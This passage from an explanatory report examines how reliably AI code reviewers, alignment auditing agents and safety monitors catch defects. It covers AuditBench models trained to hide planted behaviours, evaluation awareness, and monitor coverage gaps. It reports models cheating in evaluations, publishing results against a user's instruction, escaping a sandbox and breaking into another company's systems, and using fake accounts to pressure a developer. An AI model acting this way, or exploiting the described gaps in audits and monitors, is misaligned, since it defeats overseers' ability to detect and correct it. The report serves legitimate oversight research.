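| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist (standard review) | 8.1% | – | 78.0% |

Every change in the test contained a bug, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. They still limit how much a clean review can mean. Suppose a fifth of a team's changes had bugs like these. Even if the reviewers never raised a false alarm, a clean review from the best one would lower the chance that a change had such a bug only from 20% to about 14%, and one from Gemini Code Assist would lower it to about 19%.

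After revision, the two GPT-5 models found 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs, compared with about 27% and 26% of the medium-severity ones. The two smaller models showed no clear difference between the two severities.

AI reviewers can probably do better than these scores. There are newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the four models in the table couldn't run code or look anything up. They also saw only the change with its title and description. OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical issues once it had the whole repository. But a newer model doesn't guarantee high recall. In Paina and colleagues' test, which included GPT-5.6 Luna, no agent found more than 21% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. That task was harder in one respect, since the agents had to search whole projects instead of a single change.

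### What the filter removed and how the judges disagreed

Pereira and colleagues used filters to reduce their collection from 500 bugs to 174. One was supposed to remove bugs that a reviewer could not have inferred from the code, but its instructions suggest that it instead separated bug fixes from other kinds of change. An AI model had to keep fixes for incorrect behaviour that an earlier change might have introduced, and discard new features, documentation, performance improvements and the like. The model was given the bug report and the fix, but not the original change that a reviewer would have to examine.

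The filter may therefore have removed fewer hard bugs than its description implies. It may also have kept some bugs that nobody could have spotted at the time, for example because the code worked until something else changed. Missing one of those is weak evidence of a poor reviewer. But dropping the bugs that the researchers couldn't trace to a single change probably made the test easier, because a bug that arises from two changes together can be invisible in either one.

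The three AI judges mostly agreed about which reviews had found the known bug. For Gemini Code Assist, their figures ranged from 7.5% to 8.6% of reviews. They disagreed much more about which comments were useful. They rated between 58.1% and 98.1% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful. For GPT-5-mini after revision, one judge considered 41.7% of the comments useful and another 97.5%.

The instructions to the judges mattered too. Pereira and colleagues also tried strict and lenient versions on GPT-5.2's one-pass reviews. Across all judges and instructions, the share of useful comments ranged from 15.4% to 99.1%, while the share of bugs found stayed between 21.8% and 31.0%. Two of the three judges accepted fewer comments as useful under the lenient instructions than under the strict ones. The 78.0% for Gemini Code Assist is therefore uncertain, because it depends on the judge and the instructions,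 but a harsh judge doesn't explain the tool's low recall.

The test also has only 174 bugs, too few to establish whether GPT-5.2 or GPT-5-mini finds more. One judge's figure of 32.2% for GPT-5.2 after revision has a 95% interval of 26% to 39%.

### Bugs that human reviewers had missed

The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* is an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It examines each proposed change in stages, covering areas such as memory handling, locking and security, and a later stage tries to remove false alarms. Its developers took the 1,000 most recent changes tagged as fixing an earlier change, without filtering them, and checked whether Sashiko could find the original bugs. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of them. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 57%.

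The sample includes only bugs that passed human review, because a bug that a reviewer stopped never reached the kernel and never needed a later fix there. People would therefore score 0% on this test however good they were. The project's description also says that Sashiko is in some sense already above the human level because all of these bugs had passed human review, but the way the sample was selected means that this reason doesn't support the claim.

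The comparison can be misleading. Suppose developers submit code with 1,000 bugs, human reviewers catch 900, and Sashiko finds 54 of the remaining 100. If Sashiko would also have found 60% of the other 900, it would find 59% of all 1,000 bugs, while the human reviewers found 90%.

A team with human reviewers can still use the 53.6% to estimate how many of its reviewers' misses Sashiko would catch. The figure is close to the 64% of later-discovered bugs that Yang and colleagues' best reviewer identified in its first five comments.

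There is less evidence about Sashiko's false alarms. The Linux Foundation estimates the rate is within 20%, with most of the false alarms in a grey area, but it bases this on a limited number of manual checks. iabervon, a reader of the Linux news site LWN, warned that a convincing false alarm can waste a developer's time and even lead them to break correct code by "fixing" it. Another reader replied in *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026) that the worry seemed overblown, because they had not yet seen Sashiko report a nonexistent bug as definite. A test that only counts how many old bugs a reviewer finds doesn't measure false alarms.

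The developers of UDisks, a Linux program that manages disks with full system privileges, tried a smaller version of the same test. In February 2026, they learned that two of its functions didn't check whether the user had permission to run them. Two developers had reviewed the change that introduced the problem, and neither had noticed it. The team then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review the code. It missed the problem in two general reviews, but when asked to focus on security in a third, it found both missing checks and rated them critical.

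One could count this as a successful detection or as one success in three attempts. The developers knew what they were looking for, so they could tell that the first two reviews had failed and that a security review was worth trying. A team that didn't know about the vulnerability would have had no reason to continue after the first review.

The wording of the request also made a large difference in their other reviews. When the developers asked only for a code review of the project, the model praised the code and reported no critical issues. When they asked it to report any issues or bugs, it listed 16, three of them high priority. It reviewed the project's tests only when they asked it to, and those tests contained many of the problems. A statement that an AI model has reviewed some code therefore means little unless the reader also knows what the model was asked to do.

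### Defects that human reviewers had raised

*MCR-Bench*, a collection of 2,269 code reviews, has the opposite bias. Zheng, Wang and colleagues built it from defects that human reviewers had raised in discussions with a change's author, and removed changes that were later found to have introduced a bug (*From Static to Dynamic*, 2026). People would score 100% on this test and 0% on Sashiko's because of how the defects were chosen, so neither test shows whether people or AI models are better reviewers.

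Of the seven models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest recall, at 63.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 56.1%. Qwen3 Max had the lowest, at 34.1%. These figures are higher than those of Pereira and colleagues, but the models here could also read the review discussion up to that point, where people had already described many of the defects. Zheng and colleagues also used an AI model to extract the defects from each discussion and kept only the reviews for which three separate runs gave consistent results, which probably removed some of the more ambiguous cases.

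About 65% of the defects concerned things like naming, layout, structure and missing tests, and only 0.63% concerned security or privacy. On average, the models found 52% of the defects that could cause crashes or data loss, but these made up less than 1% of the total. A team therefore can't learn much from the overall figure about whether a reviewer would stop a dangerous change.

The test is more informative about what happens after a reviewer objects. Reviews in the collection averaged 3.8 rounds, and the models had to track which defects the author had fixed. In about a quarter of the misses that Zheng and colleagues examined, the model stopped mentioning a defect that was still there. In another 15%, it treated a partial fix as complete, and in 6.5% it accepted a developer's claim without checking the code properly. Any of these mistakes could lead a reviewer that had objected correctly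 to pass the code with the defect still in it.

Recall also depended heavily on the software around the model. When Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through PR-Agent, a review tool they had adapted for the test, the model's recall fell from 63.0% to 26.9%. For Gemini 3 Flash, it fell from 54.1% to 15.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because PR-Agent was designed for a single round of review. But a team can't assume that a review tool will find as many defects as its underlying model found in a different setup.

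### Planted bugs and real pull requests

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, compared five models on planted and real bugs and found an enormous difference. They report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 for a reviewer that finds every defect and raises no false alarms, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. A reviewer with 90% precision and 10% recall scores 0.18, as does one with 10% precision and 90% recall, even though a pass from the second would generally be much stronger evidence.

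The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on 100 planted bugs and 0.066 on 50 real pull requests. The other four models scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on the planted bugs and 0.05 or less on the pull requests. Kumar and colleagues conclude that tests with planted bugs can overstate a model's ability by a factor of about 12.

A fall was to be expected. A program planted the bugs by changing small pieces of code, much as in mutation testing, and half of the changes were five lines or fewer. The real pull requests had a median length of 117 lines and often mixed the relevant code with reformatting and other work. But the way the researchers built the real set could by itself explain much of the fall.

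The 50 real pull requests were bug fixes. Kumar and colleagues do not say whether the models saw each fix as it was written or in reverse, so that it appeared to introduce the bug. If the models saw the original fix, a good reviewer would have had little reason to object, because the change removed the bug.

The labels are a second problem, because a program marked every piece of code that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. Fixing one bug often means editing several places, and some edits may have been unrelated to the bug. Across all 150 samples, Haiku found 92 labelled defects and missed 244, or 336 in all. If each planted sample had one label, the real pull requests had about 236 labels, or nearly five each.

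Suppose a perfect reviewer writes one comment on each real pull request, correctly explaining its one bug. If each comment can match only one label, this reviewer has a precision of 100% but a recall of about 21%, so its F1 score is only 0.35. The labels alone could therefore account for much, but not all, of the gap between 0.847 and 0.066.

Kumar and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the size of the changes, since Haiku's score dropped sharply above 50 lines. But their data can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between planted and real changes. No planted change was longer than 40 lines, and all but two of the real ones were longer than 50.

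A better comparison appears elsewhere in the same paper. The researchers also ran Haiku on a separate collection of 50 real pull requests from the company Martian, for which people had curated the list of 136 expected comments. There it scored 0.364, with a recall of 41.2%. Together with Zheng and colleagues' test, this makes four results for one model:

| Test of Claude Haiku 4.5 | Source of the known defects | F1 |
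|---|---|---:|
| Kumar and colleagues, planted | A program inserted them | 0.847 |
| Kumar and colleagues, real | Every place that a bug fix edited | 0.066 |
| Martian's collection | People curated them | 0.364 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Human reviewers raised them | 0.551 |

The three scores on real pull requests differ by a factor of eight. The tests used different projects, instructions and rules for scoring matches, so the table can't establish the model's true ability. It does suggest that the 0.066 is due more to the labels than to the model. A fall from 0.847 on planted bugs to around 0.36 on real pull requests is more plausible, and would still make planted bugs a poor guide to how the model performs on real pull requests.

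That fall in recall may overstate how much easier planted bugs themselves are to find. When Mahmud compared planted and real bugs in the same chip designs, recall differed by less than four percentage points. Long and messy changes may account for much of the rest of the fall. If so, a team could make a planted test more realistic by inserting its bugs into full-sized pull requests.

The models in Kumar and colleagues' test almost never found performance bugs, such as code that sends the database a separate query for every item in a list. Four of the five models found none, and the fifth found 4.5%. As the researchers point out, the changed lines usually don't show how much data the program will handle, so a reviewer that sees only those lines may be unable to tell that the code will be slow.

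### Tests that vendors run on their own tools

Companies that sell AI reviewers also publish recall figures from their own tests, and these are often much higher. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, surveyed the tests published as of February 2026 and found that each vendor came first in its own. Jai was writing for DeepSource, which sells an AI reviewer and has published its own test.

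In one case from the survey, an AI reviewer's score differed greatly depending on who ran the test. Greptile reported that its reviewer found 82% of the bugs in 50 pull requests from five projects. Augment Code, a competitor, later tested it on 50 pull requests from the same projects, using what it called an expanded and corrected version of Greptile's data, and Greptile's reviewer scored 45%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two figures. With 50 bugs, the 95% intervals are about 69% to 90% for the first and 32% to 59% for the second. The two companies may have disagreed about which bugs were real or what counted as finding one, and Greptile's product may have changed in between. The difference could also arise without cheating, because a company that designs a test will tend to choose the kinds of bug that it built its product to find.

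Another vendor, Qodo, had an AI model insert the bugs into 100 pull requests and did not publish the list, so outsiders can't check the scoring. DeepSource used 165 known security vulnerabilities and published the individual verdicts, but no outside group had verified them by the time Jai wrote.

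## How often auditing tools find planted behaviour in AI models

A test like Sashiko's works because programmers later found and fixed the bugs that reviewers had missed. Audits of AI models have no comparable record, since a behaviour that an audit misses may never be found. Researchers therefore train an unwanted behaviour into a model and see whether an auditor can find it.

In 2025, Anthropic built a model with a hidden objective as a testbed for audits. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that rates answers during training, even in ways that users wouldn't want. Four teams investigated the model without being told the objective, and three identified it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the hidden motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe.

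People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the 2025 challenge to an agent. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of its runs, and in 42% of attempts that pooled the findings of many runs. Because a result on one model may not carry over to others, the next step was to build many models with different behaviours.

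### AuditBench

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, is a set of 56 models. Each is a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others depend on the circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

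The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on a mix of 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to admit its behaviour, again in two ways. The weaker method gave the model evasive answers to imitate. The stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before this stage, and about 2% after the stronger method.

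The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and usually had one extra tool besides ordinary chat. It audited each model 16 times with each tool, which makes 896 audits per tool. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | What the tool does | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---:|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The target continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
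| User sampling with a helper | The target writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target must begin its answers with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads conversations that another automated auditor held | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's internal activity towards a pattern linked to honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second AI model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at once. Without that model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

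Chat alone was enough to find behaviours that appear in nearly every conversation, such as flattery and self-promotion. It rarely revealed one model's favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, because the agent had no reason to claim to be one. With user sampling, in which the target writes user messages, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. The target had seen such users in training, so it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried claiming different employers and noticed the favouritism. User sampling may work less well on a behaviour that developed with fewer examples of its trigger.

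The result for Petri probably understates its usefulness, because its standard scenarios mostly give the target a chance to commit serious sabotage, which has little to do with AuditBench's behaviours. Petri also helped with different behaviours than chat did. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 without them. Running both kinds of audit would probably reveal more than running either one alone.

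### Differences between training methods

The best tool succeeded in 58.0% of audits on average, but its results differed greatly between models trained on documents and models trained on conversations. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. The overall average implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of audits of models trained on conversations. A likely reason for the gap is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when someone asks it to continue a document.

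The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. Across all tools, success rates on these models averaged 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the easiest type. Nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent do worse than chat alone, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Nobody knows which type is most like a model that picks up a bad behaviour in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that all of their models may be easier to audit than such a model, so recall on real problems could be even lower than 22.2%.

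### Evidence that the agent does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having an AI model judge whether each tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test helped the agent little. They call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often don't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the audits where the agent had text completion without a helper, it never called the tool. When the agent could choose the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway.

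A tool can also distract the agent. Honesty steering often made a model admit to faults it did not have, and the agent spent time investigating them. Agents with Petri's transcripts asked the target about a third as many questions of their own as agents without them. Half of the agents with transcripts used their questions to follow up ideas from the transcripts.

Finally, the agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A tool that reads the network's internal activity showed patterns related to competitive programming, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

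A test of a tool alone can therefore overstate the recall of an audit that uses it. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model now available, might narrow the gap. But a better agent still can't use evidence that its tools don't produce, and the tools seem to produce little on the models that are hardest to audit.

### What the success rates mean

The agent was told that someone had planted a behaviour, and to keep looking even if it felt certain that it had found it, so the 58.0% figure shouldn't be taken as the recall of a real audit. An auditor who doesn't know whether there is anything to find may stop earlier or dismiss a strange answer as a one-off.

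The agent could also submit up to ten guesses, any of which could count. If it always used all ten and at most one was right, only about one guess in 17 was correct even with the best tool, and about one in 28 with chat alone. Some of the other guesses may describe real quirks that the researchers did not remove from the original Llama model.

The test also could not measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. An agent that expects to find something and submits ten guesses would presumably report a problem in an unaltered model too.

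Suppose a developer nevertheless treats 58% as recall and initially assumes a 20% chance that a model has a behaviour of this kind. A pass lowers that chance to 9.5% if the auditor never raises false alarms, but only to 17.4% if it wrongly flags half of the models without the behaviour.

### Audits that include unaltered models

A better test would mix models that have a planted behaviour with unaltered models, without telling the auditor how many there are of each. For each model, the auditor would have to either name one planted behaviour or report that it found none. The test would then measure recall on the altered models and the false-alarm rate on the unaltered ones. If the auditor reported no planted behaviour in any of 30 unaltered models, that would be evidence that its false-alarm rate is below about 10%.

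The unaltered models should also go through harmless extra training, so that the auditor can't identify the altered ones just by signs of training. Someone would have to check each objection the auditor raises to the unaltered models, because a model without a planted behaviour may still have a real fault.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this kind at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to sort the saboteurs from the harmless models, and classified all five correctly.

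Finding all three saboteurs supports a recall of at least 37% at 95% confidence. There were no false alarms on the two harmless models, but the true rate could still be as high as 78%. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so this was a fairly easy test.

The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts, but left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. As in AuditBench, the agent failed to use evidence it had. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

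The harmless comparison models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and one gave a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. The researcher passed each harmless model without much confidence, putting the chance that it was a saboteur at less than 50%. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the comparison models had behaved as well as released ones, the agent's scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs.

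Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) provide some of the missing figures on false alarms by automated auditors in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a model's answers to questions about itself and asked it to describe the model's hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. When Claude read 50 answers from the unaltered Llama model, it raised a false alarm in 47%, 51% or 92% of trials, depending on the instructions that Llama had received.

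The 92% false-alarm rate came from instructions that forbade the model to deny having a goal. Llama usually responded by inventing one, such as keeping users engaged. Under the same instructions, the auditor exactly identified the planted behaviour in 62% of trials on 14 AuditBench models, all of the easiest type. That result is less impressive given the false-alarm rate, because an auditor that objects to 92% of sound models must object to 96% of defective ones for a pass to halve the odds of a defect.

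Most of the false alarms were vague goals that would fit almost any model, so a developer could reduce them by ignoring such goals. The developer would then also miss some planted behaviours, because one of those in AuditBench is to make users emotionally attached, and an invented goal about engagement sounds much like it.

### Newer ways of getting a model to confess

Prasanna and colleagues focused on a new way to expose hidden behaviour, which was to train a fresh copy of Llama on an altered model's answers to ordinary requests. The copy often learned about the hidden behaviour before it learned to conceal it. From only three answers, the auditor identified at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of trials on the copies, compared with 38% on the altered models.

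This is a large improvement, but the researchers used their knowledge of the planted behaviour to choose the version of each copy that confessed most. A developer who doesn't know the behaviour would have to audit every version, and each audit could produce a false alarm. When the researchers made a copy from a model with nothing planted in it, the auditor concluded "none" in only 18% of trials with 50 answers. The method also worked much worse on models with the stronger training against confession.

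In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used roughly 600 models with known behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They then attached it to 56 AuditBench models it had not seen, and 50 of them gave a correct description at least once. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits when it used the add-on as a tool, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

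These figures come from AuditBench's first release and aren't directly comparable with the 58.0% above. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that a mistake in their training data had taught many models to add an invented user reply to their answers. They corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried their add-on on a copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game. With the add-on, the model revealed 16 of its 52 trained habits, compared with two without it, but it never mentioned the objective behind them. An auditor could learn that something was wrong without learning why, and might expect correcting those 16 habits to fix the problem.

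The add-on has a high false-alarm rate. It tends to report some of the behaviours it was trained on even in models that have none of them, especially the original Llama model. Shenoy and colleagues suggest teaching it to abstain when it has nothing to report. Until that works, its reports are better used as leads for an investigation than as conclusions.

### Misses by monitors in use

Monitors in use face defects that nobody planted, so their operators need another way of finding out what they missed.

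The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system within set rules. A monitor reads the record of each attempt, including the model's reasoning and actions, and marks anything that breaks the rules. It caught every model in the analysis attempting to cheat at least some of the time.

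The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It tested the monitor on cheating that staff had identified by hand but doesn't publish the miss rate, so readers can't turn its lower bounds into estimates. If the monitor correctly flagged 95 of 1,000 attempts as cheating, the true number would be about 136 if it caught 70% of cheating and about 238 if it caught 40%.

Even a published rate would depend on how staff had found their examples. UK AISI reports that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. If staff noticed cheating mostly because a model had written about it, their collection would contain too few of the cases the model didn't mention, and recall on those could be much lower than the published rate. Asking the models doesn't solve this, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half of the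 time.

OpenAI has tested a monitor on incidents from its own use of a model that can work on a problem for days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the model had gone through the company's existing safety evaluations, but during limited internal use it did things that those evaluations had not captured. In one case, a user told it to post its results only in the company's chat, and it also published them on a public website. The model kept trying when something blocked it, whereas earlier models had tended to give up.

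OpenAI paused access, gave the model further training and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking one action at a time. It then recreated a "small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards in place. These safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

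The account doesn't give the number of situations OpenAI used, the share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught or how often they raised false alarms. A small set would leave the catch rate very uncertain. If the monitor caught eight of ten cases, for example, the 95% interval for its recall would run from 49% to 94%. OpenAI also notes that the model might not misbehave again in a replay. A replay with no alarm could therefore mean that the monitor missed something or that there was nothing to catch.

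OpenAI also built the monitor in response to these incidents, so it would be surprising if the monitor did badly on them. Its recall on new kinds of misbehaviour could be lower. The "low severity" label also seems partly due to luck. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran.

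OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards. That report is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed a circumvention. The company was also adjusting the monitor to try to interrupt users less often without weakening the safeguards. Only repeating the test on known incidents could show whether the monitor had begun to miss more of them.

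How quickly a monitor raises an alert also matters. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity to test its expanded monitoring system, so the misbehaviour was certain to be present. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. That would have left plenty of time to intervene, but this was a single incident that OpenAI already knew about.

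None of these tests covers activity that the monitor never receives. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (October 2026) reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If misbehaviour is equally common in the ineligible traffic, a monitor with 80% recall would catch between 60% and 75% of all misbehaviour. OpenAI was already expanding the system during METR's assessment, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Business Today reports that the system now covers all of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations.

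## Passing when the system can recognise the test

Researchers trained the AuditBench models not to admit their planted behaviour, but did not train them to stop it during tests. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would leave an auditor far less to find. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Suppose a test catches 60% of defective models when they behave as usual, and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Suppose also that 90% of defective models recognise the test and behave well until it ends. The test catches 60% of the remaining 10%, so its effective recall is 6%.

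Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are defective, and 180 of those recognise the test and pass. The test catches 12 of the other 20 defective models and misses 8, and it passes 760 of the 800 sound models. Of the 948 models that pass, 188 are defective, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is defective only from 20% to 19.8%. If no model had recognised the test, a pass would have lowered it to 9.5%.

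Running more tests doesn't help. If a developer runs ten independent tests and rejects any model that fails one, it will catch practically all of the 20 defective models that don't recognise tests, but it will also reject about 40% of the sound ones. Of the roughly 659 models that pass, 180 are defective, or 27%. A model that passes is therefore more likely to be defective than a model chosen at random before testing, because the models that recognise the tests always pass and the sound ones sometimes fail by chance.

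Volkswagen sold diesel cars that could recognise an official emissions test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Even with perfectly accurate instruments, the laboratory test would have caught none of these cars.

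Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a third car, from another maker, mostly met it. The road test worked because it lacked the signs that the software used to recognise a test. Volkswagen's engineers had chosen those signs, so investigators could find them in the software. A language model can react to tests without anyone writing such a rule into it, and there may be no short list of signs to find.

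### How often models recognise tests

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "I think you're testing me" during a test of whether it would flatter a user's political views, which the testers called somewhat clumsy. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a more systematic measurement from the same period. Given one transcript of a test and one of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

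Newer models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

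To show that a model can tell tests from real work, one needs to know how often it suspects a test in each, because a model that is often suspicious in tests might be just as suspicious in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI measured both rates for six models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in their test, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them. They wrote the same in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in comparable real work. The models could therefore tell the two apart fairly well, though they also mistook some real work for a test.

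OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists some signs of a test: inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A test that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness reduces recall only if it changes what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. In the example above, suppose only half of the defective models that recognise the test behave better because of it. Then 45% of defective models escape detection this way instead of 90%, effective recall is 33%, and a pass lowers the chance of a defect from 20% to 15%.

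Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring this. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews transcripts of automated audits, and an AI judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Choosing to abandon a harmful plan would matter much more than choosing to mention the suspected test.

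Surprisingly, models can do worse in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings that they meet while working, and compared the results with anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. The success rate was 61.3% when a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore the warning.

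The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by lowering every good score by a standard amount, because these scores needed to be raised, and by very different amounts. According to OpenAI, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models even though its failure rates were wrong.

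A cleaner way to measure a reaction is to change one sign and keep everything else the same. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this with the user's identity in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research group Transluce in August 2026. They presented Claude with 280 user identities through details that its programming tool normally supplies, such as an email address. A quarter were well-known people in AI. The rest were unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public.

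When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individuals had a larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence was 5.0 points lower, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

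Claude almost never mentioned any of this in its reasoning. An AI judge found an explicit mention of the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and of a possible test in 1.5%, though for Claude it had only summaries of the reasoning. Older models mentioned such things far more often. GLM-4.6, for example, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of cases, compared with under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. A monitor that looks for suspicion in the written reasoning would therefore miss most of these reactions.

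The shifts are small, and Zhong and colleagues don't consider them obviously harmful. Reacting to a famous name is also different from reacting to a test. But many alignment tests use invented people and companies, so they can't reveal behaviour that a model shows only with real ones.

An AI system can also behave badly because it mistakes a real situation for a test. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

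Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A developer who dismisses such a result because the model thought it was in a simulation is relying on the model never to mistake real use for a simulation.

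### Deliberate underperformance

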